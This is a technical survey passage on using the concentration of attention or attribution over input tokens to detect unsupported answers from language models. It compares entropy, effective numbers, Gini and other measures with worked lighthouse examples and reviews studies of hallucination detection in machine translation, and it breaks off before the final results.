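# Concentration of evidence in a few input tokens as a sign of unsupported answers

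## What it means for an answer to rest on many or few input tokens

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and computes each new token from all the text before it. When someone gives the model a document and a question, every token of both enters the computation, but some affect the answer more than others. The answer may depend on so few tokens that removing the rest wouldn't change it, or it may depend a little on each of a great many. Concentration is the degree to which an answer depends on only a few tokens.

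Several research groups have tried to use concentration as a warning sign of unsupported answers, answers whose content does not follow from the text they should rest on. These tend to read as smoothly as good ones, so a sign from inside the model would be useful. But the groups disagree about whether high or low concentration suggests that an answer is unsupported.

An invented two-page history of a lighthouse on Lake Huron gives the date of the first lighting, 3 May 1871, only once. It mentions that keepers moved into the stone house two years after the lighting and, a page later, that they left when the lamp became automatic in 1964. It names the first keeper, Angus MacDonald, but contains nothing about where he came from. Asked when the lamp was first lit, a model copies "3 May 1871". Asked how long keepers lived in the house, it answers "91 years", which it gets by combining the lighting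 date, the two-year delay and the year the keepers left. Asked where MacDonald was born, it answers "Scotland", most likely because of his surname.

The date answer and the Scotland answer may both depend on very few tokens. The corresponding answer would probably change if the digits changed or MacDonald became Kowalski, but not if most of the remaining text were cut. So a measure of how many tokens matter cannot distinguish the two answers. We also need to know which tokens matter, since the date is evidence and the surname is only a cue. And we need to know how much the history matters in total, because a model can answer largely from what it learned in training. In that case, the history's small influence could be concentrated in a few tokens or spread over many, and we would learn little from it either way.

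### Two rival hypotheses

The broad-support hypothesis is that a supported answer draws on much of the source, while a guess depends on a few cues. The reasoning is that a model has to bring together who did what, when, and under which conditions to answer faithfully, but a familiar name lets it skip that work by triggering something from training. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) state this explicitly in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*. Their detector feeds a finished answer and its source through a small second model and inspects that model's internal values. One of its eighteen signals is based on the claim that faithful reading spreads attention (the mechanism by which a model takes in information from earlier tokens) over many source tokens, while hallucinated answers often concentrate it on a few memorized ones. Oddly, another signal in the same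 detector treats narrow attention to the source as a mark of "grounding decisively".

*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) reports a finding close to the broad-support hypothesis. It distinguishes content words, such as "preheated oven" in a baking tip, from linking words, such as "the". Linking words depend mostly on earlier words in the same sentence, whereas content words also depend on distant context. Hallucinated tokens show the same pattern as linking words. This finding concerns where the supporting tokens are more than how many there are, but a model that never uses the source will also miss most of its content.

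The narrow-support hypothesis makes the opposite prediction, that a supported answer rests on a few decisive tokens while a guess draws on tokens throughout the input. This is also reasonable, because most of a document is irrelevant to any one sentence about it, and a document with no evidence has no particular passage for attention to concentrate on. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, built a check for clinical summaries on this idea. They treat attention concentrated on specific source evidence as a sign that a summary sentence is supported, and diffuse attention as a sign that it is not.

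Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2023), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, made the same prediction for questions that come with no document. A model that correctly answers "Berlin" to "What is the capital of Germany?" should focus on "Germany", and a model that is hallucinating should focus on many tokens. They illustrate this with two questions to the open model Falcon-40B. The model correctly placed the resort town of Sliema on Malta, and the weight fell on "town" and "island". It wrongly named Robert the Bruce as the hero who became guardian of Scotland in 1297 (it was William Wallace), and the weight was spread across the whole question. This is only one pair of questions, and the Malta example is slightly awkward because the word that identifies Malta is "Sliema", while "town" and "island" would fit many places.

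Neither hypothesis classifies all the lighthouse answers correctly. The broad-support hypothesis accepts the 91 years and flags the Scotland guess, but it also flags the correct date. The narrow-support hypothesis accepts the date, but it also accepts the Scotland guess and may flag the 91 years. Counting correct classifications would not settle which hypothesis is better, because the count depends on the questions. For example, if the question is the colour of the keeper's boat, which the history never mentions, a model with no cue may well spread its attention over both pages and guess "white", which the narrow-support hypothesis would correctly flag.

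### Attention, attribution and removal

Testing either hypothesis requires some estimate of what an answer depends on. Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers that revise it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe two steps in each layer. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, and then a feed-forward block, which some researchers liken to a memory that the model looks facts up in, works on each position separately. For the token at position *i*, a head gives each token *j* up to and including *i* a weight *a*ᵢⱼ. The weights sum to 1. The head then adds to the vector at position *i* the sum

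Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ

where *v*ⱼ is a vector that the head computes from token *j*. A model of ordinary size has a thousand or more heads across its layers, each with its own weights, so "the attention" of a model is always somebody's summary of a thousand different distributions.

Using attention weights to estimate dependence takes the least extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. The researcher must decide how to pool them. *AttriBoT* (2024), which compares several ways of scoring passages, adds up the weights on each passage's tokens over all heads and layers, whereas Yan and colleagues take the average. But a token's contribution is the product *a*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ, and Ferrando and colleagues point out that the weights alone ignore the size of the vectors. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.6 on a token whose vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 on a token whose vector has length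 3. The contributions have sizes 0.06 and 0.3, so the token with the smaller weight contributes five times as much. By the upper layers, the vector at the position of "1871" also contains information from neighbouring tokens, so the weight on that position doesn't measure attention to that word alone. Some tokens, often the first in the text, receive a great deal of attention while carrying little information. Researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain a model's output at all.

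Attribution scores work back from the output. The simplest kind measures how far the probability of the answer would move if a token's input vector changed by a tiny amount, which is the gradient of the output with respect to that token. Gradients can fall to almost nothing even for a token that matters, for instance when the model is already so sure of its answer that small changes no longer register. The method that Snyder and colleagues chose, integrated gradients, gets around this by following the gradient along a straight path from an uninformative baseline input *x̃* to the real input *x*:

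scoreᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x̃*ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢ *f*(*x̃* + α(*x* − *x̃*)) dα

Here *f* is the probability of the answer token, ∇ᵢ is its gradient with respect to token *i*, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In practice a short sum replaces the integral. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses 20 steps and takes the vector of the end-of-text marker as its baseline. The token scores add up to the difference between the output at the real input and at the baseline, so each score can be read as that token's contribution to the answer. Unlike attention weights, some scores can be negative.

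The most direct method is to remove a token, sentence or passage, run the model again and see how the probability of its answer changes. If deleting the sentence with the lighting date lowers the probability of "1871" from 0.9 to 0.05, the answer depended on that sentence. Researchers also use removal to check the other methods. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a standard test that removes the highest-ranked pieces of context and measures how far the likelihood of the response drops. Removal requires a new run for every piece, and a text with holes in it may be unlike anything the model saw in training, so part of the change may come from the damage rather than the lost evidence. Removing one piece at a time can also miss evidence that is repeated. If the history had given the lighting date twice, deleting either mention alone would have changed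 almost nothing, and both would have seemed unimportant.

### Unsupported and incorrect answers

If Angus MacDonald really was born in Scotland, the model's answer is true but still unsupported, because the history doesn't include that fact. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) calls this failure "correct but unsupported" and gives the example of a model that names Shakespeare as the author of *Romeo and Juliet* when the only document supplied is a biography that mentions *Hamlet*. In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024), models without instruction training frequently gave the right answer when none of the retrieved documents contained it, even though they had been told to decline in that case.

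Conversely, an answer can be supported but false if the document is wrong. If the history misprinted the year of the first lighting as 1817, it would support the false answer "1817". Some tests deliberately include wrong documents. In FaithEval, which *aiXamine* (2025) describes, some documents contradict common knowledge, for example by claiming that wood is magnetic, and the model passes if it follows the document.

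The literature uses "hallucination" for both kinds of failure, which causes confusion. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose reserving the word for output that is inconsistent with the input or the training data, and using "factuality" for agreement with the world. In one example, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and a user asks where the games took place according to that document. The answer "Paris" is true, but it is a hallucination under their definition because it contradicts the document. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the site of the latest summer games, because the answer, though out of date, is consistent with its training data.

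Snyder and colleagues instead count an answer as hallucinated when it is factually wrong, which they check by looking for the reference answer in the model's text. Yan and colleagues ask whether the source supports the sentence. The two labels would differ for Paris, and for MacDonald's birthplace if he really was a Scot. The settings also differ, because when a model answers from memory, the only source tokens are those of the question. "Berlin" does not follow from "What is the capital of Germany?" in the way that "3 May 1871" follows from the history. A finding that correct answers focus on few words of the question, even if sound, could still leave open how a supported answer draws on a document.

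### Probes, AUROC and the direction of the signal

Many detectors are probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal values to predict a label. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is one example. For each of the 1,024 attention heads in the open model Llama-2-7B, it computed a ratio comparing the average attention on the supplied text with the average attention on the words the model had already written. This ratio roughly measures how much the source matters in total, but not how widely attention spreads within it. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked which stretches of the output the supplied text failed to support. A logistic regression then learned one coefficient per head and turned the weighted sum of the ratios into a probability that a stretch was supported.

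The usual score for such a detector is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector of unsupported answers gives two unsupported answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three supported ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all three supported scores and the 0.4 is higher than two, so the detector orders five of the six pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Reversing the detector's ranking would give 0.17, which is just as informative because the ranking can be flipped back. The probe of Chuang and colleagues reached 0.91 when its training and test stretches both came from question answering, and 0.85 when they then applied it to summaries.

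A probe on concentration could reach figures like these without showing which hypothesis is right, because training picks the sign of each coefficient to fit the labels. For example, a model might have two heads whose concentration is 0.2 and 0.8 on supported answers, and 0.8 and 0.2 on unsupported ones. A probe with a positive coefficient for one head and a negative one for the other would separate the two groups perfectly, even though average concentration is 0.5 in both. Real heads may behave somewhat like this. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, found that heads behave in stable and quite different ways during faithful generation, and that departures from this behavior on hallucinated tokens occur mainly in a subset of heads. Ferrando and colleagues caution more generally that an accurate probe shows a correlation but doesn't establish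 whether the model uses the information.

To learn the direction, one has to check the signs of the coefficients or fix the direction before seeing any labels. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, predicting that broader attention would go with wrong answers. They averaged a measure of spread over all heads, with no training, and reached an AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five datasets. Because they fixed the sign in advance, a result above 0.5 counts in favour of their prediction. It is weaker evidence about whether answers are supported, since they labelled answers as correct or incorrect and measured spread over everything a head could attend to, including the model's own words. A direction found on one collection of texts also does not always hold on another. When Singh and colleagues tested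 their detector on a collection it had not been trained on, between six and nine of its signals, depending on the model, pointed the opposite way.

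## How concentration is calculated

Every measure of concentration turns a list of weights *w*ⱼ, one for each of the *T* tokens under study, into a single number. The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. A head's attention weights already meet both conditions, but attribution scores usually have to be adjusted first.

Suppose the lighthouse history is shortened to eight words, "First lit 1871, lamp became automatic in 1964", each of them one token. A model is asked how many years separate the two events and answers "93". As it writes the answer, one head puts a weight of 0.4 on each year and splits the remaining 0.2 evenly over the other six words, about 0.03 each. Two is a sensible count of the tokens this head relies on, but all eight have some weight, and the usual formulas give values between two and eight.

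### Entropy and effective numbers

The most common measure is Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σⱼ *w*ⱼ ln *w*ⱼ

Entropy is zero when one token has all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln *T*, when all *T* tokens have equal weight. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. In the example, each of the two years contributes 0.37 nats and each of the six other words contributes 0.11, for a total of 1.41 nats. The maximum for eight tokens is ln 8 = 2.08. The six other words have only a fifth of the weight but contribute almost half of the entropy, because −ln *w* is large when *w* is small.

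Entropy in nats is hard to interpret, so it helps to convert it into a number of tokens. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) points out that equal attention to *k* tokens has an entropy of ln *k*, so entropy is roughly the logarithm of the number of tokens a head attends to. Exponentiating the entropy *H* gives the effective number of tokens, *e*ᴴ. For the eight words it is 4.1, so the head's attention is as spread out as if it were divided equally among 4.1 tokens. Ecologists calculate the effective number of species in the same way. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) describes the result as the number of types in an imaginary collection that is perfectly balanced and as diverse as the real one.

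Ostmeier and colleagues use a different entropy, the 2-Rényi entropy:

*H*₂ = −ln Σⱼ *w*ⱼ²

The effective number of tokens is 1/Σ*w*ⱼ². The sum of squares is the chance of drawing the same token twice in two random draws, with the weights as probabilities. Here it is 0.327, so the effective number is 3.06. Squaring makes small weights much smaller, so the two years add 0.32 to the sum and the other six words together add only 0.007. For each head, the final feature Ostmeier and colleagues compute is 1 − Σ*w*ⱼ², which is 0 when all the attention is on one token and approaches 1 as attention spreads.

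Both effective numbers belong to one family, the Hill numbers, with an order *q* that sets how little the small weights count:

*D*_q = (Σⱼ *w*ⱼ^q)^(1/(1−q))

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) explains that the Hill number of order *q* is the exponential of the Rényi entropy of that order, and that its limit at *q* = 1 is *e*ᴴ. For the eight words, order 0 counts the tokens with any weight and gives 8. Order 1 gives 4.1, order 2 gives 3.1, and infinite order, which depends only on the largest weight, gives 2.5. *AdaRoPE* (2026) uses the same family to define an "effective sequence length" for attention, and notes that the value never rises as the order increases. Two researchers may therefore report different counts for the same head, such as about four tokens at order 1 and about three at order 2.

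### Divergence, top shares and the Gini index

Concentration can also mean distance from perfectly even attention. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. When the comparison is with equal weights of 1/*T*, it reduces to

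*D* = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ ln(*w*ⱼ*T*) = ln *T* − *H*

For the eight words, the divergence is 2.08 − 1.41 = 0.67. Divergence rises and entropy falls as the evidence becomes more concentrated. When *T* is fixed, the two measures carry the same information.

A cruder measure adds up the *k* largest weights. Here the top token holds 0.4 of the weight and the top two hold 0.8. The sum is easy to understand, but somebody has to choose *k*, and it ignores how the remaining weight is distributed.

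The Gini index comes from the study of income inequality. It sorts the weights from smallest to largest, *w*₍₁₎ to *w*₍T₎, and computes

*G* = 1 − 2 Σₖ *w*₍ₖ₎ (*T* − *k* + ½)/*T*

The index is 0 when all weights are equal and 1 − 1/*T* when a single token has all the weight. When the weights take only two values, the index is the share of the total weight held by the tokens with the larger value, minus the share of tokens that have that value. For the eight words this is 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55.

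Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures of sparsity, the signal-processing word for concentration, against six criteria that they explain in terms of wealth:

- Robin Hood: moving money from a richer person to a poorer one lowers the measure.
- Scaling: multiplying everyone's wealth by the same factor changes nothing.
- Rising Tide: giving everyone the same amount lowers it.
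- Cloning: adding an identical second population changes nothing.
- Bill Gates: if one person keeps getting richer, the measure eventually keeps rising.
- Babies: adding people with no money raises it.

Only the Gini index passed all six, and Hurley and Rickard recommend it for that reason.

The Cloning and Babies criteria are debatable for attention, though. By the Babies criterion, appending a page of text that gets no attention makes a head more concentrated. This makes sense for inequality, but the answer "93" would still rest on the same two years. Effective numbers behave more like counts. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) proves that the Hill numbers obey a replication principle: combining *n* equal-sized copies with no members in common multiplies the Hill number by *n*. If the eight words appeared twice and the head divided its attention equally between the copies, the effective number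 would double from 4.1 to 8.2, while the Gini index would stay at 0.55. The effective number is therefore the better measure of how many tokens an answer needs, and the Gini index is the better measure of how unequal the weights are.

Like the Gini index, the Theil index, ln *T* − *H*, meets all six of Hurley and Rickard's criteria, but their list omits it. The entropies they do list use squared or unnormalized coefficients, so those measures' failures don't carry over to *H*. Evening out the weights raises *H* and so lowers the Theil index, which therefore satisfies Robin Hood and Rising Tide. Scaling changes nothing once the weights sum to 1, and cloning adds ln 2 to both terms, which leaves their difference the same. Given these four criteria, two theorems in Hurley and Rickard's paper guarantee the other two, Bill Gates and Babies.

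One entry in their table looks like a mistake. It lists the ratio ℓ²/ℓ¹ as failing Rising Tide. For weights that sum to 1, this ratio is the square root of Σ*w*ⱼ². Raising the amounts 1 and 3 to 2 and 4 lowers it from 0.79 to 0.75, as the criterion requires.

### Longer texts

Adding 192 words about the weather on Lake Huron brings the text to 200 tokens. If the head keeps its 0.4 on each year and spreads the other 0.2 over the remaining 198 tokens, entropy rises from 1.41 to 2.11, which means the head has become less concentrated by that measure. Divergence from uniform rises from 0.67 to 3.19, which means it has become much more concentrated. The effective number 1/Σ*w*ⱼ² barely changes, from 3.06 to 3.12. All three results are correct. Entropy rises because the other 0.2 lies on more tokens than before, and divergence rises because two tokens out of 200 holding most of the weight is more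 lopsided than two out of eight.

A common remedy is to divide entropy by its maximum, ln *T*. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which studies reasoning models, uses this as its default score. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) does the same for image models and argues that it makes the measure interpretable regardless of the number of patches (the pieces of an image that serve as tokens). The division puts every text on a scale from 0 to 1, but length still affects the score, which drops from 0.68 to 0.40 for the head in the example.

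Keeping the peaks at 0.4 was generous to the head, however. A head first gives each token a score *s*ⱼ and then computes the weights with the softmax function:

*w*ⱼ = *e*^sⱼ / Σᵢ *e*^sᵢ

Every extra token adds to the denominator, which reduces the weight of all the others. In the eight-word text, each year has 12 times the weight of any other word. If the 192 new words score the same as the original minor words, the weight on each year falls from 0.4 to 12/222, or 0.054. Entropy then rises to 5.13 and divergence falls to 0.16.

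| Measure | More concentrated when | 8 tokens | 200 tokens, same weights on the years | 200 tokens, same scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy *H* | lower | 1.41 | 2.11 | 5.13 |
| Effective number *e*ᴴ | lower | 4.1 | 8.3 | 170 |
| Effective number 1/Σ*w*ⱼ² | lower | 3.06 | 3.12 | 101 |
| *H* / ln *T* | lower | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Divergence ln *T* − *H* | higher | 0.67 | 3.19 | 0.16 |
| Share of the top two tokens | higher | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
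| Gini index | higher | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.10 |

There is a limit to how concentrated a head's attention can stay as the text gets longer. *LM-Infinite* (2023) proves that if all scores lie between −*B* and *B*, the entropy over *T* tokens is at least ln *T* − 2*B*, so the effective number of tokens, *e*ᴴ, is at least *T* · *e*^(−2B). With scores between −2 and 2 and a text of 100,000 tokens, that is over 1,800 tokens, even if a single sentence contains everything relevant. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that attention weights must also disperse as the number of items grows when the vocabulary is finite, and traces the effect in the heads of Gemma 2B, a small open model. *DashAttention* (2026) notes that a head avoids this if it applies softmax only to its *k* highest-scoring tokens, because its entropy can then never exceed ln *k*.

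Real heads probably fall at different points between the last two columns of the table. *AdaRoPE* shows that effective length grows differently in heads that perform different tasks, so a single correction for length is unlikely to suit a whole model.

Supported and unsupported answers may come from texts of different lengths, so any detector could be picking up length instead of support. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, took the strictest precaution. They averaged only over sentence pairs with the same token counts, for example 20 in the source and 23 in the translation, because they considered other comparisons unreliable. van Dijk instead tested prompt length and answer length as predictors on a set of trivia questions, and found that both were weak predictors of which answers were correct.

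Comparing across datasets is even harder. In the experiments of Ostmeier and colleagues, average input length ranges from 26 tokens for trivia questions to 1,242 for questions that come with passages. Maximum entropy would be 3.3 nats at the shorter length and 7.1 at the longer, so a threshold on *H* chosen for the trivia questions would indicate a quite different degree of concentration in the other datasets.

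### One uninformative token

If the question is instead who built the lighthouse, the eight words don't contain the answer. Suppose the head puts 0.6 on "First", only because it opens the text, and divides the other 0.4 equally among the remaining seven words. Its entropy is 1.45, almost the same as the 1.41 of the head that found the two years.

Dropping "First" and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 shows the difference between the two heads. The seven remaining words have equal weights, so entropy is at its maximum of ln 7 = 1.95 and the effective number *e*ᴴ is 7. For the head that attended to the two years, the same steps give an effective number of 3.7, close to its original 4.1.

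Before that correction, which head is more concentrated depends on the measure. By the Gini index, it is the head focused on the two years (0.55 against 0.48). By the sum of squares, it is the head focused on "First" (an effective number of 2.6 against 3.1), because squaring gives more influence to a single large weight. A high order *q* therefore reduces the effect of a long tail of trivial weights but increases the effect of one large uninformative weight. Whoever calculates concentration still has to choose which tokens to drop, because a formula for spread can't identify them.

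### Averaging over heads and words

When researchers combine a model's attention heads, the result can reverse depending on whether they calculate entropy before or after averaging. If an input has eight words and each of eight heads puts all its weight on a different word, each head's entropy is zero, and so is their average. If researchers average the weights first, every word gets 1/8 and the entropy is 2.08, the maximum for eight words. Eight heads that each spread their attention evenly would also give 2.08.

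Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) give a two-input example in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. Two explanations with scores (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each have zero entropy, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has entropy ln 2, the maximum for two inputs. Averaging the heads' weights before computing entropy never gives a lower result than averaging their entropies, and the gap between the two results measures how much the heads' weights differ.

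Papers differ in whether they average across heads before or after taking the entropy. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* averages the weights of all heads in a layer and then takes the entropy. *Integral Transformer* (2025), which compares redesigned attention mechanisms, takes the entropy of each head and then averages. The order matters for the two rival hypotheses about supported answers. If eight heads each put all their weight on a different word, the answer has broad support because the model as a whole reads all eight words, yet the heads' mean entropy is zero. Averaging the weights first fits the broad-support hypothesis better, though it loses information about individual heads.

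Van Dijk averages concentration over the steps of an answer, which can also hide how widely the answer draws on the input. If a model copies five words from five distant places, it looks sharply focused at each step, so the answer would count as concentrated even though it draws on all five places.

The result also depends on which quantity is averaged across heads. Suppose one head puts all its weight on a single token and another spreads its weight evenly over 100. The mean of their effective numbers is 50.5. Averaging *H*₂ and then converting to an effective number gives 10. Averaging 1 − Σ*w*ⱼ², as Ostmeier and colleagues do, gives 0.495, which corresponds to an effective number just under 2. This last quantity rises from 0 to 0.5 as the effective number goes from 1 to 2, and it never reaches 1. Its average therefore depends heavily on how many heads put nearly all their weight on one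 token, and very little on whether the others use 20 tokens or 200.

### Negative attribution scores

An attribution score is negative when a token counts against the answer, but shares cannot be negative. Suppose the question is when the lamp was first lit, and the answer is "1871". The token "1871" scores 0.9, while "became", "automatic" and "1964" score −0.2 each because they support the answer "1964" instead. The remaining words score zero.

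Bhatt and colleagues take absolute values:

*p*ⱼ = |*s*ⱼ| / Σᵢ |*s*ᵢ|

They call the entropy of these shares the "complexity" of the explanation. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) applies the same measure to the token scores of text models. In the example, one share is 0.6 and the other three are 0.13 each, so the effective number *e*ᴴ is 3.0. If only the positive scores are kept, "1871" is the only token left and the effective number is 1. Voita and colleagues count only positive contributions because they looked at maps of the contributions and judged that including negative ones didn't produce reasonable patterns.

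Tokens that count against an answer do not support it, so the positive scores seem better suited to a test of support. But discarding the negative scores makes a source that strongly contradicts the answer look the same as one that merely adds nothing more. Attention weights are occasionally negative too. *Integral Transformer* has to renormalize them before computing entropy because two of the designs it examines allow values below zero.

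Bhatt and colleagues want complexity to be low because people can't take in many features at once. They did not introduce it as a sign of anything about the answer, and they use a separate criterion, faithfulness, for whether the scores match the model's behaviour. Scores concentrated on one token may therefore be wrong. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) adds that this entropy is convenient to compute but may not match what people mean by complexity. It also describes an alternative from Nguyen and Martínez, the smallest number of important features that must remain for the model's expected loss to stay within a chosen tolerance. This measure counts the necessary features directly, but it can't be calculated from a list of scores alone.

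### Spread and source share

The weights on the source rarely sum to 1, because some attention goes to the instructions and to the words the model has already written. To measure spread within the source, a researcher divides each source weight by the sum of the source weights, called the source share. Suppose the eight source words receive 0.8 of the attention for one answer, with 0.32 on each year. For another answer, they receive only 0.05, with 0.02 on each year. After the division, both answers have an entropy of 1.41 and an effective number of 4.1, although the second answer hardly uses the source.

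Measuring only the largest weights can hide even more. One variant in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* keeps the top *k* weights, rescales them to sum to 1 and takes their entropy. With *k* = 2, the lighthouse head's entropy is ln 2 in all three columns of the table above, whether the years hold 0.8 of the weight or 0.11.

Skipping the division creates a different problem. If *s* is the source share, the entropy over all tokens splits into three parts:

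*H*(all) = *h*(*s*) + *s* · *H*(source) + (1 − *s*) · *H*(rest)

where *h*(*s*) = −*s* ln *s* − (1 − *s*) ln(1 − *s*). Let everything outside the source fall on a single token, so that the last part is zero, and keep the spread within the source at 1.41. With a source share of 0.8 the total is 1.63, and with a share of 0.2 it is 0.78. The second answer looks twice as concentrated, but only because the model has turned away from the source. van Dijk, like Ostmeier and colleagues, measures spread over the whole sequence, so a low value could mean precise reading of the source or neglect of it.

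Source share and entropy can be kept distinct by reporting them separately, as Voita and colleagues do. Their method divides the full responsibility for each translated word between the source tokens and the words already translated, which gives the source share directly. They then rescale the source contributions and compute their entropy. As a translation proceeded, the source share declined, while entropy rose over roughly the first two-thirds and then fell, before jumping at the final punctuation mark. Singh and colleagues also use source attention and entropy as separate signals in their detector, but they add a third signal that divides one by the other. This ratio has the same value for a share of 0.8 with an entropy of 2 as for a share of 0.4 with an entropy of 1.

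Neither number depends on which source tokens hold the weight, so a head with 0.4 on "lamp" and 0.4 on "in" gets the same values as the head that attends to the two years. Hurley and Rickard require that a measure of sparsity stay the same when the coefficients are shuffled.

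## Hallucinated translations and neglected source words

Translation is the clearest case for the broad-support hypothesis because a translation has to convey the whole source, whereas a model can usually answer a question about a document from a sentence or two. Dropping even a short word such as "not" can reverse the meaning. Nearly every source token should therefore influence a good translation, and a translation that depends on only a few has probably lost most of the content. Translation researchers mostly use "hallucination" for output that is largely or wholly unrelated to the source.

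The argument applies to the translation as a whole, not to each word. To write "window", a German-to-English model needs little more than "Fenster". A model can translate perfectly with very narrow attention at every step, as long as the attention moves along the sentence and has covered all of it by the end. To distinguish this from attention that stays on a single comma throughout, one can average the attention over all steps before measuring its spread, or measure whether it moves.

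The translation models in these studies have an encoder, which computes a vector for each source token, and a decoder, which writes the translation. The decoder's cross-attention heads attend only to source tokens, so each head's weights sum to 1 over the source. This makes spread easy to measure, because none of the weight goes to the words already translated. But the weights don't measure the source share, because they sum to 1 even when the decoder barely uses the heads' output.

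### The end-of-sentence token

A special token marks the end of each source sentence. It stands for no word, so a decoder that attends to little else has hardly anything to translate from. Several groups came to see this attention pattern as typical of hallucination. In 2018, Lee and colleagues inserted random tokens into the source sentences given to recurrent models, an older design, and concluded from the attention maps that a hallucinating model relies on a small set of source tokens at every step. Berard, Calapodescu and Roux (2019) and Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) linked hallucination more specifically to attention that falls mostly on the end-of-sentence token. But Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* that the only support for this view was a qualitative look at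 individual examples.

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, checked the claim on a much larger scale. They trained a small German-to-English model and had it translate about 1.3 million clean sentences that it had not seen in training. Hallucinations are very rare under such ordinary conditions, so they searched for suspicious translations with ten different methods, including quality metrics, the model's own confidence and two measures of odd attention. For each method they took the 250 worst-scoring translations and sampled another 250 from roughly the worst 0.4%. Professional translators then labelled the resulting 3,415 translations. They judged 60% to be correct, and most of the rest had ordinary errors. They labelled 294 as hallucinations, of three types:

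- Fully detached (118): a sentence about moving into the rooms, opening the windows and admiring the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."
- Strongly detached (90): a complaint about the price of bus and subway tickets in Stockholm became a sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm.
- Oscillatory (86), meaning that words or phrases repeat: "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

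The two attention measures performed very differently. The first is the share of attention on the end-of-sentence token, and nearly all the translations it flagged as hallucinated were correct. The second, which Berard and colleagues had used to clean training data, is the proportion of source words whose attention, summed over all steps of the translation, is below 0.2. Among the methods that don't need a reference translation, only the model's confidence did better than this second measure. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins found the difference surprising because both measures were meant to catch the same pattern.

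The two measures can disagree. If a source of nine words and an end-of-sentence token yields a ten-word translation, each translated word distributes attention of 1 across the source tokens, for a total of 10. If the end-of-sentence token gets 6 of this and the nine source words split the other 4 equally, the end-of-sentence share is 0.6, but each source word still gets 0.44 and none counts as ignored. If the end-of-sentence token gets 9, each source word gets 0.11 and all nine count as ignored. Heavy attention to an empty token is harmless if enough is left for the words. Source words can also be ignored when the end-of-sentence share is low, because the attention is on a comma or a full stop. The measure of ignored words also flags translations that stop too early, in which attention moves normally along the sentence but never reaches its end.

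Xu and colleagues tested the claim on another language pair, using attribution scores instead of attention weights. The end-of-sentence token accounted for 10.8% of the source's total contribution in hallucinated translations and 11.2% in normal ones. The specific claim fails in both tests, but neither refutes the more general idea that hallucinated translations neglect most source words.

### Distance from even attention and from good translations

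Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, replaced these rules of thumb with a general measure of how unusual a translation's attention is. They average the cross-attention weights over all heads in the decoder's last layer, then over the steps of the translation. This gives a single distribution over the source tokens, in which πⱼ is token *j*'s share of the total attention. Because they average before measuring how unusual the attention is, a translation whose attention moves through the sentence one word at a time gets a fairly even distribution.

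They then calculate the cheapest way of turning this distribution into another one by moving weight between tokens, a problem that mathematicians call optimal transport. Their first detector compares the distribution with equal weights of 1/*n* on all *n* source tokens, and every move costs the same however far the weight travels. The total cost is

*d* = ½ Σⱼ |πⱼ − 1/*n*|

which is just the fraction of the attention that would have to move. If the full stop in a ten-token sentence has a weight of 0.55 and the other nine tokens have 0.05 each, the full stop has 0.45 too much, so *d* is 0.45. Like the other measures of concentration, *d* ignores which token holds the weight.

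The second detector compares the distribution with those of good translations, drawn from 250,000 of the same model's translations that an automatic quality metric had rated highly. It selects up to 1,000 whose length is within 10% of that of the translation under test, and averages the distances to the four nearest. In this detector, distance is the amount of weight moved multiplied by the number of positions it travels. Moving half the weight from the first token to the tenth adds 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, while moving it to the second adds only 0.5. A combined detector uses the first detector's distance when it is extremely high compared with those of good translations, and the second detector's distance otherwise.

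Nobody trained these detectors on labelled hallucinations, and the first always treats concentrated attention as suspicious, so an AUROC above 0.5 for it counts in favour of the broad-support hypothesis. Guerreiro and colleagues tested the detectors on the 3,415 labelled translations, with these results:

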